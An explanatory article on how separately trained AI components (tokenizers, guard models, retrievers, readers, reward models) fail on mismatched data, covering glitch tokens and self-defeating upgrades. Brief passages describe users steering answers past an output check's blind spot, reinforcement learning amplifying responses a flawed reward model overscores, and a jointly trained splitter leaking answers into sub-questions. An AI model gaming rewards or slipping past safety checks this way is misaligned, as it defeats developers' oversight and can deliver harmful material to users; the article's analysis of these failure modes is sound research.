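# Failures that arise when an AI system's parts are trained on mismatched data

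## Why separately trained parts can disagree

Most AI products, including chat assistants and search engines that write their own answers, consist of several machine-learning models and ordinary programs connected in sequence. Each of these is a component, trained or built separately from the others. When one component's output becomes another's input, the first is upstream and the second is downstream. Nearly every component gets its behaviour from examples, which different people collect at different times and for different purposes. Problems can arise when an upstream component produces output that the downstream component's examples did not cover, even though both may have done well when their makers tested them alone.

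AI systems with separately trained parts are common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task over several steps) and found that 59% of the deployed agents combined more than one model. The figure is rough because many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events. It probably also leaves out parts that few builders would call models, such as tokenizers.

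### One question through a chat system

Suppose a customer asks an online clothes shop's chat assistant whether she can return a jacket from the sale.

The tokenizer first cuts the user's question into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes byte-pair encoding, the method that almost all current language models use. It starts from single bytes and keeps joining the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The developer of the language model normally trains the tokenizer too, but some developers reuse parts of another developer's. The first 100,000 joining rules in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 are copies of those in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, and Meta added about 28,000 more.

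A guard model then classifies the question as harmful or harmless, and the system can block it before anything else happens. Guard models learn from prompts and responses with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Large developers such as Meta, Google and Nvidia train and publish guard models, and a shop would usually use one of these. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples, part human-annotated and part synthetic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model that classifies only prompts. Language models generated its training data from a written statement of what is and isn't permitted.

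The retriever searches the shop's documents and picks the few that look most relevant. Most retrievers turn the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and choose the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Retrievers learn from questions paired with relevant passages and with passages that only look relevant. Universities and companies that sell embedding models do most of this training. For example, the supervised data in *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) consists of 1.56 million queries from public collections, mostly web searches, trivia and encyclopedia questions, and little of it resembles a shop's returns policy.

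The reader is the large language model that writes an answer from the question and the retrieved documents. Retrieving first and then writing is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An AI lab trains the reader on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and then on examples and ratings of good responses. The shop rents access to it. Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues examined through interviews, 17 used a closed model, and 70% of the teams relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its weights.

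An output check classifies the answer before the customer sees it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines prompt moderation as judging whether a request is unsafe, and response moderation as judging whether a response is unsafe given the request. The same guard model often does both, so the input and output checks often have the same maker. But a guard model learns response moderation from examples of responses, and its maker chooses which models those come from. The Qwen Team took unsafe responses from base models, which have had no safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produce any. It took examples of written-out reasoning from its own models and DeepSeek's. The shop's reader, which writes the answers being checked, may not be any of these models.

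The lab uses the reward model while training the reader by reinforcement learning, not when the system answers the customer's question. The model in training, known as the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The lab that trains the policy usually trains the reward model too, or adopts a published one. Collections of pairs vary widely in size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports 82,000 pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 26 million. Some of the *Nemotron-Cascade* pairs contain responses from DeepSeek models, so the reward model learned partly from responses that did not come from the policy it would later score.

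### Why nobody trains the whole chain at once

The parts belong to different organisations. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot much like the shop's. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a client developer adds the guardrails and the company's documents. Each can generally see and control only its own part. Training the parts together would require access to everyone's weights and data, which suppliers rarely share. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations in public documents about the AI industry and attributes the division of labour to specialisation, which makes each supplier more efficient. The count includes chipmakers and investors, so it shows how dispersed the industry is but is a poor guide to how many firms contribute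 to any one product.

Parts are also updated on different schedules. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, point out that a company may retrain a personalisation model every few hours, but no one could retrain a large language model that often. This mismatch caused problems for the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, whose prompts and tests had come to depend on how one model version behaved. A newer, more capable version could break the product, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

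To train a retriever and a reader together in the simplest way, someone has to mark the correct passage for every training question. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* that this labour pushes teams to train the retriever on one body of text and the reader on another. Changing the retriever also takes a lot of computation, because its embeddings of every stored document go out of date and the operator has to compute them again.

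The last obstacle is mathematical. Training a neural network means calculating whether a slight increase in each of its internal numbers would raise or lower the final error, then adjusting the numbers accordingly. This calculation (the gradient) runs backwards from the output through every step, and each step must respond smoothly to small changes. But a slight change in the retriever's scores either leaves the top ten documents as they were or swaps one whole document for another. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the reason that the reader's errors ordinarily give the retriever no information about which documents would have helped. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about multi-component systems in general. A tokenizer that learns by counting has no gradient at all.

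Researchers have found ways around the document-picking problem. He and colleagues make a hard selection when the system runs forward and substitute a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. Cao and colleagues treat the right passage as an unknown. If *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *h* a passage, then

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) · p(y | x, h)

where the retriever supplies the first factor and the reader the second. With 24 million Wikipedia passages the full sum is out of reach, so they sample likely passages instead. Both groups report better answers than earlier methods gave. But He and colleagues freeze the component that encodes documents, and Cao and colleagues do so in all but one experiment, because updating it would mean re-encoding the collection during training. Even "end-to-end" training tends to leave a piece out.

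Some engineers would keep the parts separate even if they could join them. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) argues against forcing a new embedding model to stay compatible with its predecessor during training, because the constraint might make the new model worse at its main task. Ordinary software also relies on independent parts, and the approach works well there. According to Wu and colleagues, learned models differ from software modules because they have no explicit specification of what they do. The closest substitute is a description of the model's training data.

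### Three forms of mismatch

A component's training distribution is the kinds of input in its training data and how often each occurred. A data mismatch is a difference between that distribution and the inputs the component receives from other components or from users. A coverage gap is a kind of input that the system can produce or accept but that was rare or absent in a component's training data.

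*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying differences between training and deployment data, represents all inputs as a mixture of kinds, each weighted by how common it is. Training and deployment have different weights.

Some kinds of input may have a training weight of zero, so the component first receives them after training. In one of the ten datasets, a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of fields scored 49.6% on photographs from countries absent from its training set. A second model, whose training set included some photographs from those countries, scored 63.3% on the same test. The second model is needed because wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to find. A drop in one model's accuracy between countries would have combined that difficulty with the effect of unfamiliar data.

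The training data may also contain every kind of example, but in different proportions from those seen in use. This changes how much each kind of error counts, and the training proportions also affect where a classifier sets the boundary between categories. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the guard model classified some borderline cases as "safe" instead of "unsafe".

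The inputs may also change after training, either because new kinds appear or because the proportions of existing kinds shift. In this case, the tests before launch were accurate when the developer ran them. Wu and colleagues note that replacing an upstream model can change what a downstream model receives even if the downstream model's own test set stays fixed. Vejendla measured a case of this in retrieval, using three collections of a million texts each. When a new model encoded the queries but the stored texts kept their old embeddings, recall was between 59% and 72% of what re-encoding the texts would have given. A small adapter that translates new embeddings into approximations of old ones raised this to 98% or 99%. Vejendla counted the texts the new model would have picked as correct, so the loss measures disagreement between the two encoders, and the effect on a reader's answers could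 be smaller.

Statisticians have older names for much of this. Data mismatch concerns only the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer to each input the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists covariate shift separately from "concept shift", in which the correct answer itself changes, as it would if the shop shortened its returns period.

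A mismatch does not always do harm. Koh and colleagues examined several other real shifts, including product reviews from different categories and years, that caused no appreciable loss of accuracy. They left these shifts out of the benchmark.

### A rare input that average accuracy hides

Suppose the shop's output check errs on 2% of ordinary answers and on 60% of a rare kind, R. R might be answers that contain long stretches of a model's written-out reasoning. If *p* is the share of R among all inputs, the total error is

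0.02 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p = 0.02 + 0.58p

| Situation | Share of R | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 0.1% | 2.06% |
| An upstream component produces R often | 20% | 13.6% |
| Something seeks out R | near 100% | approaches 60% |

All three rows use the same output check. The shop could produce the middle row unintentionally by switching to a reader that tends to show its reasoning. Errors would then rise more than sixfold, even though the check stayed the same.

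The bottom row requires something that pushes inputs towards R. A user who wants forbidden material and notices that the check misses it in answers of this kind can ask for every answer in that form. If the operator has many thousands of users, this will barely change the overall error rate. Reinforcement learning can produce the same concentration without anyone intending it. If a reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some kind of response, training makes that kind more common, because it selects only for high scores. An exploitable gap is a mismatch into which an adversary or a training process can steer inputs for some gain, such as forbidden material or a higher score. Whether the steering succeeds depends on further conditions, such as feedback about which inputs got through.

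Average test accuracy is a poor way to find such a gap. A test set of 10,000 answers in the training proportions would contain about ten of kind R, which would account for about six of the roughly 206 errors. If a developer repaired the weakness completely, so that the check erred on only 2% of R, the total error rate would fall from 2.06% to 2.00%. The standard error of an estimate from 10,000 answers is about 0.14 percentage points, so both the original fault and its repair would be too small to detect. A test set of 1,000 would have a better than one-in-three chance of containing no answers of kind R.

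Real classifiers show the same pattern. Koh and colleagues assembled a dataset of online comments, some of them toxic, that mention various demographic groups. A standard classifier was right on 92.2% of comments overall but on only 56.0% for the worst combination of group and correct label. Giving extra weight to the worst-performing group during training raised the 56.0% to 70.0%, which suggests that the training proportions cause much of the gap. They don't cause all of it, since some comments are harder to classify than others.

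Koh and colleagues could find the weak group because their data recorded which groups each comment mentioned. To test a component on R, someone must first think of R as a category. In a system with components from several suppliers, the people who test the output check may not know that another company's component has started to produce R.

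## A better depth estimator that made a car detector worse

When changing one component of a system stops the others from working well with it, retraining the others does not always fix the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu and colleagues improved the depth estimator in a vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use, then retrained the car and pedestrian detectors that depended on it. Most of the detectors became less accurate. They call this a self-defeating improvement, meaning that an upstream model gets better on its own test but at least one downstream model gets worse, even after retraining.

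### The swap and its effects

Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road at the same moment. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two pictures. A neural network estimates this shift, called the disparity, for every pixel of the left-hand picture, and a fixed program converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, much like the output of a laser scanner. One detector searches the points and the photographs for cars, and another for pedestrians. Wu and colleagues tried two published detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes.

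Depth is a constant divided by disparity, z = C / d. A small disparity error Δd therefore shifts the estimated depth by about (z² / C) · Δd, so the same error misplaces an object sixteen times as far at 40 metres as at 10. The old network was trained to minimise depth error, which gives distant objects the most weight, whereas the new one was trained to minimise disparity error, which counts the same at any distance. The networks' test also measured disparity error, and the new network's average was lower, at 1.21 compared with 1.28.

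That average improved even though the estimates got worse beyond 20 metres. Within 20 metres the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but it rose from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres, and from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres. The averages imply that about four-fifths of the measured pixels were within 20 metres, so the gains there outweighed the losses farther away.

Wu and colleagues trained each detector separately on each network's output. The scores below are average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms. The last column shows the detectors' scores with the true disparities.

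| Detector | Old depth network | New depth network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors lost about a point, and also lost about a point on a second measure based on a view of the scene from above. Every detector did far better with the true disparities, so accurate depth does help. Wu and colleagues say the likely reason for the drop is that most cars were fairly far away, where the new network's estimates had become worse, while its gains were at other distances. This explanation fits the numbers, but a direct test would need separate scores for near and far cars.

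The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new network was better, so the detectors should have improved. Instead, Point-RCNN lost almost seven points, while Frustum PointNet stayed level in the table and lost two points on the view from above. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included pedestrians at every distance. The new network's points were noisier for distant people, which may have made the shape of a pedestrian harder to learn. To check, they retrained the detectors without pedestrians beyond 20 metres. Point-RCNN then scored 34.20 with the new depth network and 30.53 with the old one, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 and 44.10. This only returned Point-RCNN to about the 34.42 it had reached with the old network and the full training set, but Frustum PointNet ended up three points better than before the swap.

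Data mismatch explains part of the pedestrian result. The training set contained distant pedestrians that the test left out, and removing them eliminated the drop in score. But the same mismatch existed with the old depth network, where the distant pedestrians lowered Frustum PointNet's score by only one point and raised Point-RCNN's by four. The car result involves no data mismatch of this kind, because each car detector used the same depth network in training and testing. The problem there was that the depth network's test gave credit for improvements that mattered little for detecting cars.

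### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into parts. Write *v* for the upstream model, *w* for the downstream model that training actually produces, and R(w, v) for the error rate of the two together. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream model for *v*'s outputs, wₕ the best one of the permitted type (the best linear classifier, say), and R* the error rate of an ideal system. Then

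R(w, v) − R* = [R(w†, v) − R*] + [R(wₕ, v) − R(w†, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(wₕ, v)]

The brackets are, in order, the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. Suppose they are 3, 4 and 3 percentage points. An upgrade that cuts the upstream error to 1 but raises the approximation error to 8 increases the total error from 10 points to 12, even though the upstream model now supplies better information.

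Upstream error is the error that no downstream model could remove, because *v*'s output lacks something the task needs. An upgrade can increase it through loss mismatch, where the upstream test penalises errors that don't matter downstream or doesn't penalise ones that do. Another cause is distribution mismatch, where the upstream test concentrates on cases that matter little downstream. Wu and colleagues describe an image model that learns to separate cats from dogs. It may improve by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, which would ruin a downstream model that tells breeds apart. They also cite earlier work in which some training techniques raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, but made the networks less useful for other recognition tasks.

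They attribute the loss in car detection to upstream error. But the detectors also receive the photographs, and an unlimited detector could work out the depth from those, however poor the depth network's output. The attribution therefore makes sense only if no realistic detector could redo the depth estimation.

Wu and colleagues illustrate approximation error with an upstream model that predicts each example's position on a plane and a downstream model that separates red examples from green with a straight line. The upgraded upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but separating them there requires a more curved boundary, so the best straight line makes more mistakes than before. Something similar happens in distillation, which trains a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's outputs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a "capacity gap", in which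 a larger teacher does not always produce a better student, because the student has more trouble learning from it. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), it is less clear how much this gap matters in practice.

In the illustration of estimation error, the downstream model can draw a curve but has only six labelled examples to learn from. A good curve exists both before and after the upgrade, but the one needed afterwards is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether approximation or estimation error caused the pedestrian result, but their repair points to estimation error. A Point-RCNN detector trained only on nearby pedestrians scored 6.6 points higher than one of the same type trained on all pedestrians, with the same depth network. So a better detector of that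 type existed, and training on all pedestrians had failed to find it.

With two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well they complement each other. Wu and colleagues call this part the compatibility error, which is the gap between the second upstream model and the best possible partner for the first. Suppose an input is positive only if it passes two checks. Model *u* evaluates one check and is right 70% of the time. Model *v* evaluates the other and is right 90% of the time. A downstream model that answers "positive" only when both do is always right. Replacing *u* with a copy of *v* raises that upstream model's accuracy to 90%, but the downstream model then has no information about one of the checks and can be right at most 90% of the time. In another of the paper's examples, the downstream model relies on two upstream models' errors offsetting each other, and correcting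 one model removes the offset. Wu and colleagues suggest that advertising systems could have such problems. A model that predicts clicks and one that predicts purchases have closely related targets, since nobody buys through an advertisement without clicking on it first.

### What retraining leaves in place

Stale inputs are the easier problem to fix. Encoding the stored documents again removes the disagreement that Vejendla measured between old and new embeddings. Similarly, retraining a downstream model removes the mismatch with its changed inputs. However, retraining can't restore information that an upstream model discards or give a linear classifier a curved decision boundary. More training examples would help with estimation error, but retraining on the same number may not.

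One way to deal with lost information is to send the original input past the component that loses it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Decomposition Tax*, using chains of language-model calls that solve mathematics problems. Each stage normally sees only the previous stage's output. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems in one benchmark this way and 55.5% when every later stage could also see the original problem. In a chain with one hand-off that dropped information, showing the problem again to the stage after the hand-off recovered 23.5 of a possible 25 points for the same model. Showing it to the stage before the hand-off made the final answers slightly worse for all seven models on that benchmark, but for only three of seven on another. Giving an upstream component more information can therefore make the final result worse, although this isn't a self-defeating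 improvement in the full sense, because Bu and colleagues retrained nothing and did not score the earlier stage's own output.

Another option is to train the upstream model on the final result. Wu and colleagues warn that several downstream tasks may require conflicting changes to it. Even with a single task, the parts can stop performing their intended functions. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a question-splitting model together with a system that answered the resulting sub-questions. Accuracy rose, but largely because the splitter had begun to put the answer in the sub-questions. When they restricted the splitter to its intended role, 86% of the gain disappeared.

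*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the components separate but gives each one a learned scoring function that predicts how its output will affect the final result. It accepts a change only if the whole system improves on a small validation set. This addresses loss mismatch directly, and across five systems it beat the strongest alternatives by an average of about 12%. But the scoring functions need continual updating, because when one component changes, the scoring functions for later components start to receive inputs outside their training distribution. The original data mismatch then recurs in the scoring functions.

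### Later evidence from image generators and language models

The 2021 experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic system, but not that they are common. It compares two depth networks on one dataset, without error bars. The one-point loss in car detection is small, although it appeared with both detector designs and on both measures. The result also depends on using disparity error as the upstream test. If the test had measured depth error, the old network might well have scored better, and nobody would have called the change an improvement. Current large language models can use far more varied inputs than a 2021 detector, which should reduce approximation error, but this doesn't help when the information never reaches the model.

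No published test of a deployed language-model pipeline appears to meet the whole definition, including the retraining. Image generators are the closest match. Many have an encoder that compresses pictures and a separately trained generator that produces new compressed pictures, which a decoder then turns into images. Developers usually judge the encoder by how well the decoder can reconstruct the original pictures. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained new generators for each of 13 encoders. Encoders with more accurate pixel-level reconstruction tended to give worse generated images, with a correlation of about −0.8. Another common reconstruction measure, which compares whole sets of images statistically, had almost no relationship with the quality of the generated images.

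Their explanation is that an encoder can reconstruct pictures more accurately if it keeps their compressed forms far apart. A generator makes new images partly by blending ones it has seen, and blends of widely separated pictures tend to decode into nonsense. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a test that blends each compressed picture with its nearest neighbour and checks whether the result still looks real. The test's scores had a correlation of between 0.82 and 0.92 with the quality of generated images.

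The 13 encoders differ in many ways besides reconstruction quality, so the correlation alone doesn't show what would happen after a particular upgrade. *Denoising Vision Transformer Autoencoder with Spectral Self-Regularization* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, in which reconstruction consistently improved and generation got worse as the compressed representation got larger. But *KVAE* (2026) describes this trade-off as holding for a fixed amount of generator training. If more training would remove the trade-off, the cause is estimation error, and a developer with a larger budget could avoid it.

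The same can happen with the reward models used to train language models, which are usually judged by accuracy, meaning how often they rank two responses correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave likely responses very similar scores. Such small differences provide a weak training signal for reinforcement learning. Over a few passes through the training data, this model improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues constructed the perfect ranker to show this effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary accuracy gains backfire. They also found that the best of four published reward models varied with the policy being trained, which is harder to attribute to an artificial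 setup.

A weaker version of the problem occurs with tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 small language models from three families, each built to isolate the effect of the tokenizer. Tokenizer choice changed performance by several percentage points, but none of 29 measures of tokenizer quality predicted it reliably, and the strongest overall correlation was 0.27. A developer who improves a tokenizer on one of these measures therefore has little basis for predicting whether the language model will get better or worse.

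In pipelines that combine existing models without retraining them, better parts usually help. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) reports that a system often performs better as each part improves, and *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) found that stronger models generally improved a system in which a manager model directs several workers. But *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on a set of public-health claims, the same reader model gave better answers with a basic retriever than with a state-of-the-art one that had higher retrieval scores. On ordinary question answering, better retrieval generally went with better answers.

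A more common problem may be that improvements overlap. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured three changes to a retrieval system separately and calculated that together they should raise its retrieval score by 47%. The combined pipeline gained 17%. Across 17 combinations, the gain was 7% to 72% smaller than predicted, so every combination still helped. The shortfall seems to be partly because two of the changes filtered out some of the same poor results. An operator can detect both overlap and harm by running the whole system with the old and new versions of a component, but the component's supplier often has no access to the rest of the system.

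## Tokens that the language model never learned

Even a developer who builds both a tokenizer and a language model usually trains them at different times and on different text. The tokenizer comes first and learns from a smaller sample, or the developer reuses one from an older model. Some tokens may then occur rarely or never in the language model's training text. These are under-trained tokens, and people call them glitch tokens when they cause odd behaviour, such as a model failing to repeat a word. This coverage gap is unusually clear because researchers can test every token in a finite vocabulary, whereas nobody can list every input that a retriever or a guard model might receive.

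### How a string gets its own token

Because byte-pair encoding chooses merges by frequency alone, an odd string can get its own token before an ordinary word does. Suppose a tokenizer's training sample consists of the word "dog" three times and "zog", the name of a prolific forum user, five times. The vocabulary starts with the letters d, g, o and z, and each merge adds one token.

| Step | Most common pair | Occurrences | New token | The sample afterwards |
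|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + g | 8 | og | d+og three times, z+og five times |
| 2 | z + og | 5 | zog | d+og three times, zog five times |
| 3 | d + og | 3 | dog | dog three times, zog five times |

With a vocabulary limit of six tokens, the forum user's name would get a token and the ordinary word "dog" would not. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. Real tokenizers start from all 256 possible bytes, so they can also encode words that the sample lacked. For example, "fog" would become "f" and "og".

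The language model receives tokens rather than letters. For each token, it looks up an embedding, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These numbers start out random, and training gradually adjusts them. If the model's training text doesn't include the forum, no example adjusts the embedding of "zog", so it carries no information about the string's meaning or spelling. The model may have learned "z" and "og" well, but this doesn't help because the tokenizer always turns "zog" into the single token.

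### SolidGoldMagikarp

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. Cooper and Watkins reported a set of similar strings in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. GPT sometimes insulted Watkins. Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token and so should give the same answer each time.

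Other people then found more examples, mostly by searching manually, one model at a time. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a largely automatic method for finding under-trained tokens, and found them in every model they tested. The method requires a model's weights but not its training data, which few developers publish.

### How to find under-trained tokens from the weights

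Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer alone by decoding each token into text and encoding that text again. If the result is a different token or several tokens, ordinary text can never produce the original one, so the model has probably never received it. In Cohere's Command R models, they found more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens this way. The check doesn't work for tokens that contain only part of a character, which occur in scripts that need several bytes per character, because they don't decode to readable text. Land and Bartolo set both groups aside and look for under-trained tokens among the rest.

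The next signal is the length, or norm, of a token's input embedding. An example changes this embedding only if the token occurs in it. Many developers also use weight decay, a rule that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. If the token never occurs and the learning rate η stays constant, its embedding after *T* steps is

e_T = (1 − ηλ)^T · e₀

where λ is the strength of the decay and e₀ the random starting point. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 100,000 steps would reduce the embedding to about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay it would keep its starting length, which is usually small too. A very short embedding therefore suggests that the model rarely or never encountered the token.

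Some models use the same embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them, and this signal fails there because every prediction changes every embedding. At each position, the model computes a vector *h* and gives token *i* a score Eᵢ · h, where Eᵢ is the token's output embedding. It then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. A basic training step changes the output embedding by

ΔEᵢ = −η · (pᵢ − yᵢ) · h

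where yᵢ is 1 if token *i* really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, the change is always −η · pᵢ · h, which pushes the embedding away from *h*. All unseen tokens get pushed away from the same vectors, so their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

To use this, Land and Bartolo need a few tokens that they know the model never saw. Developers often reserve spare tokens for later use, and some byte values never occur in valid text. The average of these tokens' output embeddings, *u*, serves as a reference, and the cosine distance of any other token from it is

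1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ · ‖u‖)

A small distance means that the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as those of tokens that the model never saw.

Both signals rank tokens but give no natural cut-off, so the last step is to prompt the model. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and try three prompts that should almost always make the model repeat the token. One prompt shows about twenty identical examples of a device repeating its input. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% every time. This test is strict, so it misses some troublesome tokens. In OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a test of nearly the whole vocabulary found 191 bad tokens, and 175 of them were in the most suspicious 2%.

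OLMo also provided the best evidence that rarity in training produces these signals, because its developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in the training data. The signals followed the counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. These tokens all come from one model, so differences between models in size or training method can't explain the pattern.

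### The same tokenizer with different training text

Developers have reused some tokenizers for models with very different training data, so Land and Bartolo's results for these models amount to a natural experiment.

| Tokenizer | Model | Parameters | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 103 | 999 |
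| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 20 billion | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 6.7 billion | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | 178 | 993 |

GPT-J and Phi-2 use OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, but other developers trained them on their own text. Both models failed on " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not among the confirmed under-trained tokens for GPT-2. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, as were the models GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it had more than twelve times as many confirmed tokens as either model.

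Within the GPT-2 group, the count of confirmed tokens rises with model size, so the effects of size and data can't be separated. The GPT-NeoX group is more informative because Pythia and OLMo are about the same size. Data probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, despite using the same tokenizer and presumably similar training text. Command R and the larger Command R+ differed by a similar factor. Model size or the length of training may account for these gaps.

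Land and Bartolo suspect that the way weight decay is applied affects how badly a model handles rare tokens. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, it applied only to the embeddings of tokens in use at each step, whereas in OLMo it applied to all embeddings and shrank those of unseen tokens almost to zero. Land and Bartolo also had to use different signals to select candidate tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, because only GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output.

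OLMo's vocabulary includes more than 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks that the tokenizer can no longer produce, although many of them seem to have occurred during training. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to an update to the tokenizer software. A new version of the software can therefore create a data mismatch by splitting the same text differently.

Land and Bartolo conclude that, across all the models they tested, the most important factors in how many tokens a model fails to learn are the size of the vocabulary and whether the tokenizer was trained on text like the model's. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B has a large vocabulary and a tokenizer borrowed from OpenAI, which Alibaba extended from about 100,000 tokens to more than 150,000. It failed on 2,450 of 2,966 candidate tokens. Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary also extends that OpenAI tokenizer, failed on 556 of 2,540.

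### Leftover fragments and strings from a single source

Some under-trained tokens would exist even if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. In the example with "dog" and "zog", "og" never occurs on its own after the third merge, but it stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer builds the longer tokens from it.

Real vocabularies contain many such fragments. GPT-2's has a token for " practition", an intermediate step in forming "practitioner". OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, contains " practition" without the rest of the word only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and broken lines. Fragments may also explain why GPT-NeoX 20B had any confirmed tokens, since two of the ten were "FFIRMED" and " affidav".

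Byte-pair encoding also causes trouble because it counts how often a pair occurs but not how many documents it comes from. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has a token more than 60 letters long made of placeholder text run together, including the typo "ipum" for "ipsum". Land and Bartolo traced it to a single document in the tokenizer's training data, which repeats the string to illustrate long variable names in Java. The intermediate merges that built this token created many other useless ones.

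Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, studied this problem in code tokenizers. They trained an ordinary tokenizer on a random 0.25% of a collection of code, then trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on the collection. Of the 646 most suspicious tokens, 640 failed Land and Bartolo's test, so testing more tokens would probably have revealed more failures. A larger model might have done better, though.

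The tokenizer's sample came from the same source as the model's training text, but this was not enough to prevent unlearned tokens. In a sample of about 36,000 files, a few files full of one name can make it look common even though it is extremely rare in the full collection. Several tokens among the first 5,000 merges, including "PHPFHIR", came from a single project called FHIR.

Chizhov and colleagues changed how the tokenizer chooses its next merge. Their best version scores each pair by

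F · log R · L

where *F* is how often the pair occurs, *R* the number of software projects that contain it and *L* the number of programming languages. A pair from only one project scores zero however often it occurs, because log 1 = 0. The number of confirmed tokens fell from 640 to 44, and the tokenizer compressed unfamiliar code slightly better than before. Most of what remained was fragments of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN", which this method can't remove. So overrepresented sources probably caused most of the failures in this experiment, and leftover fragments caused far fewer. The method might also work on ordinary prose, with documents or books in place of projects, but Chizhov and colleagues did not test this.

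### gpt-oss, GPT-5 and newer models

OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models' tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o, and their training text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, many of which appear to come from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. OpenAI may have filtered the models' training text more strictly than the tokenizer's, but it has published neither dataset.

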